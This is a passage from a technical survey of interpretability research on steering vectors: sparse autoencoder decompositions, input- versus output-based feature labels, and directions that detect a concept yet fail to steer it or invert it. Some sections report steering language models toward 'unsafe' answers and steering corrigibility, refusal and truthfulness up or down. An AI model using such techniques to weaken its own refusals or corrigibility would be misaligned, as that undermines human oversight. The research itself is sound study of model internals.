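Another approach is to encode h₊ and h₋ separately and subtract the feature strengths. Both inputs are then ordinary activations, so each bias does the job it learned in training, and the differences can be negative. This addresses both faults. Soo and colleagues chose the targets for their steering method in this way. Mayne and colleagues recommend the approach for interpreting steering vectors but did not test it. They warn that it uses the SAE twice for every pair of prompts, which gives its errors more chance to accumulate. If e₊ and e₋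 are the parts of the two activations that the SAE fails to rebuild, then

v = Σ_i (f_i(h₊) − f_i(h₋)) d_i + (e₊ − e₋)

and the last term has no labels. Whatever makes the vector work might be in that term.

Conmy and Nanda had tested this in the same set of notes from Google DeepMind. They steered GPT-2 XL with a vector equal to the activations for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus those for "I do not talk about weddings constantly". They compared versions of the vector by how often the model wrote about weddings and how much the steering damaged its ordinary predictions. They encoded both sets of activations with a sparse autoencoder, subtracted one set of features from the other, and rebuilt a vector from the difference. The rebuilt vector did notably worse than the original at medium vector lengths and slightly better at very small or large ones, so some of the original's effect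 was lost in the autoencoder's reconstruction errors.

Conmy and Nanda also tried keeping only the features clearly connected to weddings, but the resulting vector was worse than the original at every strength. A similar cut-down vector improved drastically when they added the three to five strongest features that were active only on the negative prompt, which is direct evidence that negative components matter for steering. This surprised them because the first three of these features seemed to concern the word "constantly" and had no obvious link to weddings. A researcher who selects features by their labels would have left them out.

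A single labelled SAE feature can sometimes replace a steering vector. In earlier work, subtracting the activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" gave a vector that makes GPT-2 XL write angry text. Conmy and Nanda found that the SAE feature most active at the end of "Anger" steered better than the whole vector, although it accounted for only 16% of the summed feature strengths at that token. The SAE was not particularly good, as most of its features were never active. Even the full set of features could not quite replace the steering vector for weddings.

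### Training an SAE on the differences

Feeding v into an SAE is a problem because the SAE was trained on activations, while v is a difference between activations. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore trained a small SAE on differences, in a method they call Steering Vector Dissection. They applied it to biomedical and "unsafe" vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, at half and three quarters of each model's depth. The biomedical vectors contrasted questions and answers about medical research (positive) with general instructions (negative). The "unsafe" vectors contrasted the most harmful answers in a safety dataset (positive) with safe ones (negative).

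The differences came from pairing every positive activation with the most similar negative activation in the same batch and subtracting one from the other. An activation contains information about both the current word and its context. Similar activations are likely to come from similar words, so the subtraction should mostly leave the difference in context.

The SAE has only 16 features, about four of which are active on each input, and its decoder has no bias. Each difference is approximately a sum of a few decoder columns with non-negative coefficients. Training the SAE on differences avoids the bias error because the encoder's biases are fitted to them. Negative components can have their own columns. If the positive texts often lack some concept, the SAE can learn a column that points away from that concept and use it with a positive coefficient.

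The columns describe the kinds of difference between the two datasets, but they only approximately decompose the difference-in-means steering vector. Several positive activations can share the same negative partner, and some negative activations have none, so the average of the paired differences can differ from the difference between the two overall averages.

### Labelling by steering and checking the label

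Hiramatsu and colleagues labeled each newly trained column by measuring its effect. They steered the model with the column on ten general instructions and also collected the model's unsteered answers. A language model compared the two sets and inferred which concept the steering had added. A smaller language model then tested the label on 128 new instructions, scoring each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the label. They kept a column only if its average score was above 1 and its label was relevant to the positive texts. Several judges then voted to remove columns that duplicated others.

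This effect-based reading includes a test that the label can fail, unlike most of the methods described so far. But the test uses the same steering strength as the labelling, so the label may not hold at other strengths. A score of 2 also means only that the labelled concept is present in the answer, so the score doesn't fall if the column has a second effect that the label leaves out.

For the biomedical vector in the later Qwen layer, the four surviving columns had labels about cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings, and diseases and their complications. To measure how consistent each column was, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered on another 128 instructions and had a language model name the most prominent new concept in each answer. They converted the names into embedding vectors and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs, which is high if steering adds the same concept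 every time. As a simpler alternative to the SAE, they also took the top 16 singular vectors of the differences, in both signs, and labelled and filtered them the same way.

| Vector | Model and layer | Difference in means | SAE columns, average | Singular vectors, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Biomedical | Qwen, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Biomedical | Llama, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
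| Biomedical | Llama, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 0.384 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| Unsafe | Llama, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 | 0.373 |
| Unsafe | Llama, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 | 0.385 |

The SAE columns were more consistent than difference in means in seven of the eight settings. In the eighth, the difference-in-means vector happened to be almost entirely about cyberattacks. Part of the SAE's advantage comes from the filtering, since randomly chosen individual differences also became more consistent after the same filter. In most settings, though, the SAE gave a larger number of usable vectors than random choice did, and those vectors were more consistent.

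The singular vectors scored higher than the SAE columns in five of the eight settings, so the SAE isn't necessary for consistency. But the SAE found different concepts. For the unsafe vector in the later Llama layer, it gave columns about disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives, while the only singular vector that remained made the model use the word "online". Using more features gave finer concepts with the SAE but not with singular vectors.

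Consistency is also a weak test of meaning. A column that inserts the same word into every answer would score very high on consistency, and one of the biomedical columns is labeled "Frequent use of the word 'patients'". Language models wrote the labels, checked them and measured the consistency. Hiramatsu and colleagues had no human labels for comparison. They also note that the columns vary with the random starting point, the data and the number of features, although the main concepts were broadly the same across starting points.

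The most useful result for an auditor may be that the unsafe vectors contained columns with labels such as "Claims the request is illegal or prohibited". The name "unsafe" came from the data used to build the vector, but one of the vector's components made the model object to requests. That component would be hard to find in the vector's average effect because the other components counteract it.

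### Labels from inputs and labels from outputs

Most labels in existing SAEs describe what activates a feature, but someone studying a steering vector wants to know what the feature does to the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues compared three sources of labels in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. In each case, a language model writes the label after seeing different evidence:

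- MaxAct uses the texts on which the feature is most active.
- VocabProj uses the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature's decoder vector.
- TokenChange runs the model on 32 short random texts with the feature held at a high value, and takes the tokens whose scores change most on average.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call both VocabProj and TokenChange output-centric, but only TokenChange measures a feature's whole effect on the scores. VocabProj is a direction-based reading, so it includes only the direct part of that effect.

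They tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. It failed if none of the ten activated the feature, so scores can fall well below 50%. For the output test, they had the model write text with the feature amplified, and again with each of two random features amplified. A judge then had to pick the set of texts that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

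The table gives the percentages of labels that passed the input test and the output test, in that order. The last two rows combine all three sources, either by showing all the evidence to one language model or by joining the three finished labels.

| Source of label | Gemma 2 2B, residual stream SAE | Gemma 2 2B, MLP SAE | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream SAE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
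| MaxAct | 56.6 / 49.2 | 50.4 / 35.1 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 20.9 / 37.2 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 22.3 / 40.3 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| All evidence together | 66.6 / 64.9 | 55.7 / 48.7 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Three labels joined | 57.7 / 66.9 | 31.6 / 49.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

MaxAct did best of the three on the input test in every column. The other two usually did better on the output test, but for the Llama SAE, MaxAct beat VocabProj by more than seven points and was level with TokenChange. For the Gemma MLP features, MaxAct scored 35.1% on the output test, which is hardly better than guessing, so its labels are almost useless for predicting what those features do.

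Combining the sources helped most for the Gemma SAEs, where the best combination beat each source alone on both tests. For the Llama neurons, though, VocabProj alone had the best output score. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that the output test is fairly noisy. It also checks only whether a label fits its feature better than it fits two random ones, so a vague label can pass.

The output-based labels also take much less computation to produce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every MLP feature in Gemma 2 2B takes roughly 140 times as many operations with MaxAct as with VocabProj, and nearly 400 times as many as with TokenChange. MaxAct takes more because it must search a large collection of text for the few passages that activate each feature.

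### How the two kinds of label differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj labels by hand for 100 Gemma features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the MaxAct label. For another 23%, the labels described different but compatible aspects of the feature, and for the remaining 13% they had no clear connection. The share of unrelated labels may be higher among features in general, since this sample excluded features whose labels had failed either test.

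Labels based on the text that activates a feature can complement labels based on the tokens it promotes. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog version of the paper, describes a feature that is most active on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes tokens such as "week", "day" and "year". The feature seems to help the model write phrases such as "election year". If it appeared in the decomposition of a steering vector, the label "political events" would suggest that the vector makes the model discuss politics, when it might only make the model mention dates.

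Labels based on outputs can also describe features that have no labels based on inputs. In some Gemma SAEs, up to 29% of features are "dead", meaning that no text in the reference dataset activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled these features and wrote prompts using the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream SAEs but only 9% in the MLP SAEs. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a single word after the marker that starts a text. A steering vector could contain such a feature, which an auditor who relied on activating texts could not label.

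In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne found that labels from a standard automated system failed 38% of the time, in some cases because the labels missed that a feature's main role was to affect the output. They built an AI agent that could form hypotheses and test them with interventions, but its labels scored no better than the standard system's. They suspect that the scoring method may have a ceiling, which could hide a real improvement.

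### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, turned the difference between inputs and outputs into two scores for each feature. Both start from the top 20 tokens that the logit lens gives for the feature's decoder vector. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". They find the token on the list that ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

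P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without it. It is close to 1 if amplifying the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the listed tokens.

They calculated both scores for 100 random features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and features in between scored low on both. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. The token list from projecting a feature therefore mostly shows what activates it in early layers and what it promotes in late layers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues likewise found that VocabProj did worse on the output test in early layers.

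Two features from the 2B model show the difference. One, in layer 22, has "hair" and its variants at the top of its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by the right amount makes the model write about a girl whose hair is a mess. The other, in layer 8, has variants of "primary" at the top of its list, an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it moderately has no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly makes the model write "school" again and again. The later layers seem to respond as if the model had just read "primary", and "school" is a likely next word. In terms of the earlier algebra, the direct part of the effect favours "primary", but the indirect part favours "school" and is larger.

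Features with high scores of both kinds can behave similarly. One such feature has "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it makes the model repeat "lenses", which is further down.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for steering. Without selection, steered texts of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. When they used only features that scored above 0.9, the average was 1.1 to 1.4. Selecting the same number of features at random gave no improvement. This test partly repeats the definition of the score, since both count tokens from the same list.

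A better test is AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model grades the text. Selecting features by output score raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with the lower SAE scores published with the benchmark. Compared with their own unselected features, the improvement is about 1.9-fold at layer 20 and 1.2-fold at layer 31. The selection also drops concepts whose features score poorly, so the new averages cover an easier set. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* still supports the conclusion that the texts that activate a feature are a poor guide to steering with it. It reports that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing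 it.

A high output score is good evidence that a feature does what its token list suggests. A low score is harder to interpret, because a feature can strongly affect tokens that aren't on its list. For example, the score could miss the effect of the month feature that Chalnev and colleagues studied if that feature's list contains months but not the digits of years.

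## Directions that detect a concept but do not produce it

A model may make no use of a vector that separates examples of a concept from other examples, and in some cases adding the vector suppresses the concept. Researchers often name a vector after the data they built it from. If a vector built from deceptive and honest answers gives higher scores to the deceptive ones, they call it a deception vector and expect that adding it will make the model deceive more. They base this expectation on the separation, which is easy to measure and often nearly perfect, and assume that the model uses the vector to represent deception.

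A direction's ability to separate two kinds of input is weak evidence that the model uses it, because many different directions can separate the same inputs. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about real and invented places, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and built two vectors to tell the questions apart. One was the difference in means. The other was the average unembedding row of cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of confident ones, such as "The". Both vectors separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, yet their cosine similarity was only 0.11.

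### Separate scores for detection and steering

In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained tiny transformers on artificial languages, so they knew what the models had to keep track of. In a language of arithmetic expressions, one SAE feature was active exactly when the sequence needed one more expression. When this feature was fixed at its maximum, at zero or at minus its maximum, the model still wrote as many expressions as each example needed, up to eight. Fixing a feature for adjectives had no visible effect on the share of adjectives either. The arithmetic model would struggle to write valid sequences without some kind of count, so it probably takes the count from elsewhere in the activation.

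Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared several methods on ten topics, such as yoga and coffee, in four models. Their linear probes identified the topic with 100% accuracy on test sentences. But steering with the probes took much larger edits than steering with logit lens directions, which usually worked best. The test suited the logit lens, because each topic was a word or name and an edit succeeded if that word or name appeared in the output. Prompting the model to discuss the topic worked better than any of the edits.

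*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured detection and steering for 500 concepts, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the methods learned from 144 examples, some with the concept and some without. A language model wrote the responses that contained it. The detection score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. For steering, a language model graded how well the text expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three grades, from 0 to 2.

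| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |

The top three methods detect concepts about equally well, but their steering scores differ by a factor of more than five. The linear probe steers no better than the first principal component, even though it detects concepts far better. Choosing SAE features by how well they detect the concept greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. Arad and colleagues later improved steering on the same benchmark by choosing features for their effect on the output. A method can get a low steering score because it damages the text or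 because the concept is missing, so the table doesn't show how often each method failed to produce the concept.

### Why the best detector may steer poorly

A detector can improve by using coordinates that contain no information about the concept. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is c + n and the second is n, where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is unrelated noise. The difference in means is (1, 0), which is a poor detector if n varies a lot. The vector (1, −1) subtracts the noise and detects the concept perfectly.

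Now suppose the later layers use only the first coordinate. A step of length 1 raises that coordinate by 1 along (1, 0), but by only 0.71 along (1, −1). The step along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate by 0.71, which could have side effects. If the later layers instead subtracted the noise, (1, −1) would be the better steering vector, so finding out which vector works better in a real model requires an experiment.

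Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran this experiment on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They tested a range of directions

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. A small λ corrects for noise, and a large λ gives the difference in means. In the invented example, if the noise has variance s², the formula gives (s² + λ, −s²), which moves from (1, −1) towards (1, 0) as λ grows. To compare steering fairly, they adjusted each direction's strength until it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

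Detection was best when λ was about equal to the average variance per coordinate, with an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance, which gives directions closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, steering with the best detector had only 21 to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference in means. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, but Sadeghi and Becker attribute most of this exception to using different texts for detection and steering. In a wider test over ten depths, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference in means as the best direction for detection in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. An auditor who kept only the vector with the highest AUC would often discard the better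 steering vector.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gives a similar result for conflicting instructions in Llama 3.1 8B. The direction with the strongest linear separation reached a steering score of only 0.156, compared with 0.530 for an average of several probes.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split a vector's effect into three factors, which helps to explain why good detectors can fail. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. Adding a small vector v changes the token scores by Δz = W_U J v. To first order, the total probability of the concept's tokens then changes by

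Cov_p(r, Δz) = σ_p(Δz) · σ_p(r) · Corr_p(r, Δz)

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation weight each token by its probability.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much v changes the scores of any tokens the model might plausibly write. The second, responsiveness, depends only on the prompt. If the concept's tokens have a total probability P, responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), which is 0.5 when P is 0.5 and about 0.01 when P is 0.0001. The third, alignment, measures whether v raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to the others. Only alignment can be negative, so its sign determines whether a small step promotes or suppresses the concept. None of the three depends on how well v detects the concept.

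In tests with 50 concepts in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, low capacity reduced the effect of difference-in-means vectors by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a vector suppress its own concept. Alignment also varied within a single prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the vector for "green" had an alignment of 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last word. Adding the vector at "green" had 3.2 times as large a first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" as adding it at the last word, although capacity was highest at the last word.

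Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average capacity for each concept. Median steering performance improved by 17% in Llama and by 118% in Gemma, with the other two models in between. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes had therefore put much of their weight on directions that hardly affect the later layers, and needed little of that weight to detect the concept. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference in means, so the restriction mainly corrects a flaw in the probes.

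### Vectors that suppress the concept they detect

A vector with a strong effect opposite to the expected one is more likely to mislead an auditor than a vector with little effect, which is easy to notice when steering. When Galeone and colleagues added the difference-in-means vector that separated invented places from real ones, the model refused less often and made up more answers. The tokens closest to the vector were a mixture that suggested differences in question wording.

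Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such reversals systematically. They computed the difference in means of single attention heads' outputs and added it back to the same head with strength α. Let S(α) be the average score for the concept over a set of questions. They call a vector inverted if it meets three conditions:

- It separates the concept well, with higher values for examples that have it. In the experiments, this meant an AUC of at least 0.85, or 0.8 for truthfulness.
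- It has a large reversed effect, which is the highest S(α) for α ≤ 0 minus the lowest S(α) for α ≥ 0.
- S(α) falls fairly steadily as α rises, with a rank correlation of −0.5 or lower.

All three conditions apply only at strengths that don't degrade the output. The last condition is needed because α = 0 belongs to both ranges, so the reversed effect is never negative. A vector that lowers the score in both directions would also have a positive reversed effect, but its score wouldn't fall steadily.

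The experiments covered corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia (preferring smaller, earlier rewards), refusal and truthfulness in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. While the model answered multiple-choice questions, Torop and colleagues steered every head that separated the concept well. For each of the 15 combinations of model and concept, they selected the three inverted vectors with the largest effects and three regular ones for comparison, then retested them on new questions. One inverted vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, but Qwen's wealth-seeking score fell with every increase in steering strength.

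Inverted vectors therefore occur in all three models and for all five concepts, but the experiment doesn't show how common they are, because selecting three from each combination of model and concept gives 45 vectors whatever the true proportion. The result also concerns single heads, whereas a vector for the whole residual stream combines the outputs of many heads.

Some heads may respond to a concept by counteracting it. Their activity would then indicate that the concept is present, but increasing it would not produce more of the concept. Cheng and colleagues found heads that worked against a refusal vector, and McGrath and colleagues found late layers that cancelled the effects of earlier ones, so language models have components that could play this role. Torop and colleagues don't establish the mechanism.

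### Predicting the sign from later heads

Testing every head by generating text would take a lot of computation. Torop and colleagues instead check whether steering one head makes later heads look as if the concept were present. For each later head that separates the concept well, they compute

κ(α) = E[(change in the head's output) · μ] / SD(ordinary output · μ)

where μ is the later head's own difference in means. The numerator is the average movement towards the concept, and the denominator is the usual spread along the same direction. The representation response is the slope of the best straight line through κ(α) as α varies. If strengths of 1 and 2 move the later head by −0.2 and −0.4 standard deviations, for example, the response is −0.2. Averaging over all the selected later heads gives one score for the steered head, and a negative score predicts that its vector is inverted.

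The measurement takes place at the last token of each question, before the model writes anything. For corrigibility in Gemma, it took 3 seconds at one steering strength, while generating open-ended answers took nearly 3 minutes. The sign of the score, with negative meaning inverted, correctly classified 81% of the 90 selected vectors, and the scores had an AUC of 0.91. Accuracy may be lower for an ordinary set of heads, because Torop and colleagues chose vectors with large and fairly steady effects. The AUC rose to 0.99 for the 36 vectors with the strongest and steadiest effects, which suggests that weaker vectors are harder to classify.

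The representation response is based on effects, but it measures them with directions chosen for detection. A later head's vector could also be inverted. The method relies on the average over many later heads to follow the model's behaviour, even if some of those heads don't.

### Flipping the inverted vectors

Inference-Time Intervention, a steering method from 2023, selects the attention heads that best separate a concept and steers all of them with the same sign. If some of their vectors are inverted, those heads counteract the others. Torop and colleagues modified the method to reverse the sign for every head with a negative score. They compared the two versions on promoting and suppressing each of the five concepts in the three models, with a language model grading open-ended answers.

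Reversing the signs gave better results in 27 of the 30 experiments, with gains from 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. Unsteered Gemma scored 0.71 for truthfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. When the aim was to promote truthfulness, the original method left the score at 0.71, while the corrected method raised it to 0.82. When the aim was to suppress truthfulness, the original method gave 0.75, a rise small enough to be noise, and the corrected method gave 0.65.

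The largest percentages need some caution. The 138% gain, for corrigibility in Gemma, may be relative to steering that did very little, because tuning had selected the weakest available strength for the original method, for both promotion and suppression. Still, gains in 27 experiments are good evidence that wrongly signed heads are a practical problem for this method. They are also some indirect evidence that inversion isn't rare among the heads that detect a concept best, though they don't show how common it is.

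### When geometry does predict steering

Other directions both detect and control a behaviour. Galeone and colleagues took the unembedding row for an opening brace and subtracted the row for the marker that opens a code block. Projecting activations onto this direction showed whether Gemma 2 2B was about to wrap its JSON output in a code block. On every query, adding the direction in the last six layers stopped the model from doing so. None of 100 random directions had this effect. They derived the direction from the unembedding and added it close to the output, where direction-based readings are most reliable.

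Geometry can also help predict how reliably a vector will steer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, Braun built a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs of activations at one layer of Llama 2 7B Chat and tested it on 500 other questions. Steering shifted the model away from the intended answer on about a third of the questions overall, with a range of 3% to 50% across datasets.

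Two measurements on the training activations predicted which datasets would steer well. One is agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other is separation along the vector, the distance between the two group means divided by the groups' typical standard deviation. Datasets with higher values of either tended to have larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

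If the differences have similar lengths, their agreement is roughly the length of their average, the steering vector, divided by their typical length. In the most steerable datasets, individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector, which implies an agreement of about 0.5. In the least steerable ones, they were more than four times as long, so agreement was below about 0.25. When agreement is this low, adding a single vector is a poor substitute for the different changes that individual questions require.

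These correlations are a good reason to check agreement and separation before steering, and to expect unreliable results when either is low. But they come from one model, and high values don't establish which way a particular vector will shift the model's output. All of Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors separated their concepts well. The measured separation also depends on the direction chosen. For Braun's less steerable datasets, the two groups overlapped along the steering vector, but other linear classifiers still separated them almost completely.

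The angle between a detection vector and a control vector is even less useful for predicting whether a behaviour can be steered. Galeone and colleagues initially considered using it, but when they built the two vectors independently, the cosine similarity was close to chance for both steerable and unsteerable behaviours.

Making the differences agree more does not necessarily improve steering either. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding instructions or worked examples increased agreement, but no type of prompt produced clearly better steering. This is likely because the added text contributes the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference helps to produce the behaviour.

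Vectors from different types of prompt had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions matched much less, and were negatively correlated for some pairs of prompt types. Similar average effects therefore don't show that two vectors do the same thing.

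## Effects that do not identify what a direction means

Different vectors can have exactly the same effect. In the two-token model described earlier, the later layer turns the steering vector v = (3, 0.5) into (0, 3.5), which favours "no". It produces the same result from v′ = (0, 3.5), because it uses only the sum of the two coordinates. The logit lens gives "yes" for v and "no" for v′, but someone who saw only the outputs couldn't tell which vector the researcher had added.

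### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this ambiguity is unavoidable. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from rescaled copies, gives the same outputs for every prompt and steering strength. Their main argument has four steps:

1. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the output scores by αJv. Here J runs all the way to the scores, so it includes the unembedding.
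2. J has a null space, which means that there are directions v₀ with J v₀ = 0.
3. J(v + v₀) therefore equals J v, so adding v₀ to the steering vector leaves the output unchanged.
4. Any multiple of v₀ works equally well, so infinitely many vectors share the effect of v.

In the two-token model, v₀ = (−3, 3) turns v into v′.

The second step is the weakest, because Venkatesh and Kurapath's assumptions don't guarantee a null space. They assume that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output. J has about 50,000 rows, one per token, and only about 4,000 columns, so every direction could change the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect many directions to have tiny effects, because a model's outputs vary along relatively few dimensions. But tiny effects are still nonzero, and they grow with the steering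 strength. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for directions in the residual stream after layer 8 of GPT-2 small that have no effect on any later component, and found none.

The proof also assumes that the same v₀ works for every prompt, although J changes with the prompt. Exact null directions exist for a single prompt. For example, a change that only lengthens the input to the final normalisation has no effect on its output. But the direction that lengthens this input differs between prompts, because the input does. If a second prompt made the later layer of the two-token model inactive, v would favour "yes" and v′ would favour "no". Testing on varied prompts therefore reduces the ambiguity, though it may not leave a single vector.

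Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, from symmetry. One could multiply all the activations at a layer by an invertible matrix A and adjust the later weights to compensate. The model would behave as before, but the steering vector v would become Av. This is a good reason not to interpret a vector's coordinates without the weights that act on them. The argument doesn't show that v and Av have the same effect in one model with fixed weights, which is what matters to someone steering it.

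One study built difference-in-means vectors for formality, politeness and humour at the middle layer of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It added a random orthogonal vector to each, then compared the texts produced with the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. It scored the texts using lists of marker words, sentence length and other features of style. Over ten random vectors per trait, the average difference in scores was 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama. By convention, a difference below 0.2 is negligible.

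This would support the theory if the original vectors had clearly changed the text, but another of their results makes that doubtful. Steering with the random vectors alone gave 96 to 101% of the original vectors' effect. Under the theory, a vector in the null space does nothing by itself. So either the random vectors weren't in the null space, or they did nothing and the original vectors did nothing measurable either. Perhaps neither kind of vector moved these scores much at the strength used. Testing this would require comparing the steered texts with unsteered ones, as well as with each other.

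There is better evidence that different vectors can produce the same behaviour. A search mentioned earlier found hundreds of orthogonal vectors that make a model write code, and Cheng and colleagues' refusal vectors act through much the same circuits despite low cosine similarity. These vectors need to have the same effect only on the measured behaviour, a much weaker condition than having the same effect on every output.

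The ambiguity matters little for a claim about what a vector does, since all the equivalent vectors have the same effect. It is a problem for the claim that a vector is the model's own representation of politeness. It also affects interpretations based on a vector's direction, because adding v₀ can change the vector's closest tokens and its cosine similarity to other vectors.

Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions that would each make the vector unique, but leave testing them to future work:

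- The traits are statistically independent and non-Gaussian, and combine linearly in the activation.
- The vector has few non-zero entries, and the researcher measures its effect on enough outputs.
- The researcher observes the trait in several settings, where incidental correlations change but the trait's own signal doesn't.
- The vectors at successive layers have a known relationship.

The first condition seems unlikely to hold for traits such as formality and politeness, which often occur together. The second depends on the choice of coordinates, since a vector made of three SAE features can have thousands of non-zero entries in the residual stream. The third is the easiest to pursue because it mostly requires more varied prompts.

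### Steering far beyond natural sizes

Even if a vector were unique, its effect might depend on pushing the model into a state it never reaches by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this by asking whether function vectors, the task vectors that Todd and colleagues introduced, work by recreating the activation the model produces when it performs the task normally.

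Shih and colleagues chose one setting per model in which steering worked well: turning verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and translating English into Spanish in Llama 3.1 8B. They used 64 new prompts for each setting. Each prompt contained ten worked examples with shuffled answers and had a matching version with the correct answers. They intervened at the last token of the shuffled prompt and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one. As a reference, they replaced the last token's state with its state from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. This replacement produced the right answer every time, and they set its average gain to 1.

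| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| The same vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| State copied from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Natural change for that prompt, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Function vector for another task | 0.665 | −0.028 |
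| Random vector | 0.175 | −0.316 |

The natural change is the difference between the last token's states in the correct and shuffled prompts. The function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled down to the length of a typical natural change, they had almost no effect, and copying the natural state had almost none either. The last four rows use vectors of the same length as the function vector in the first row.

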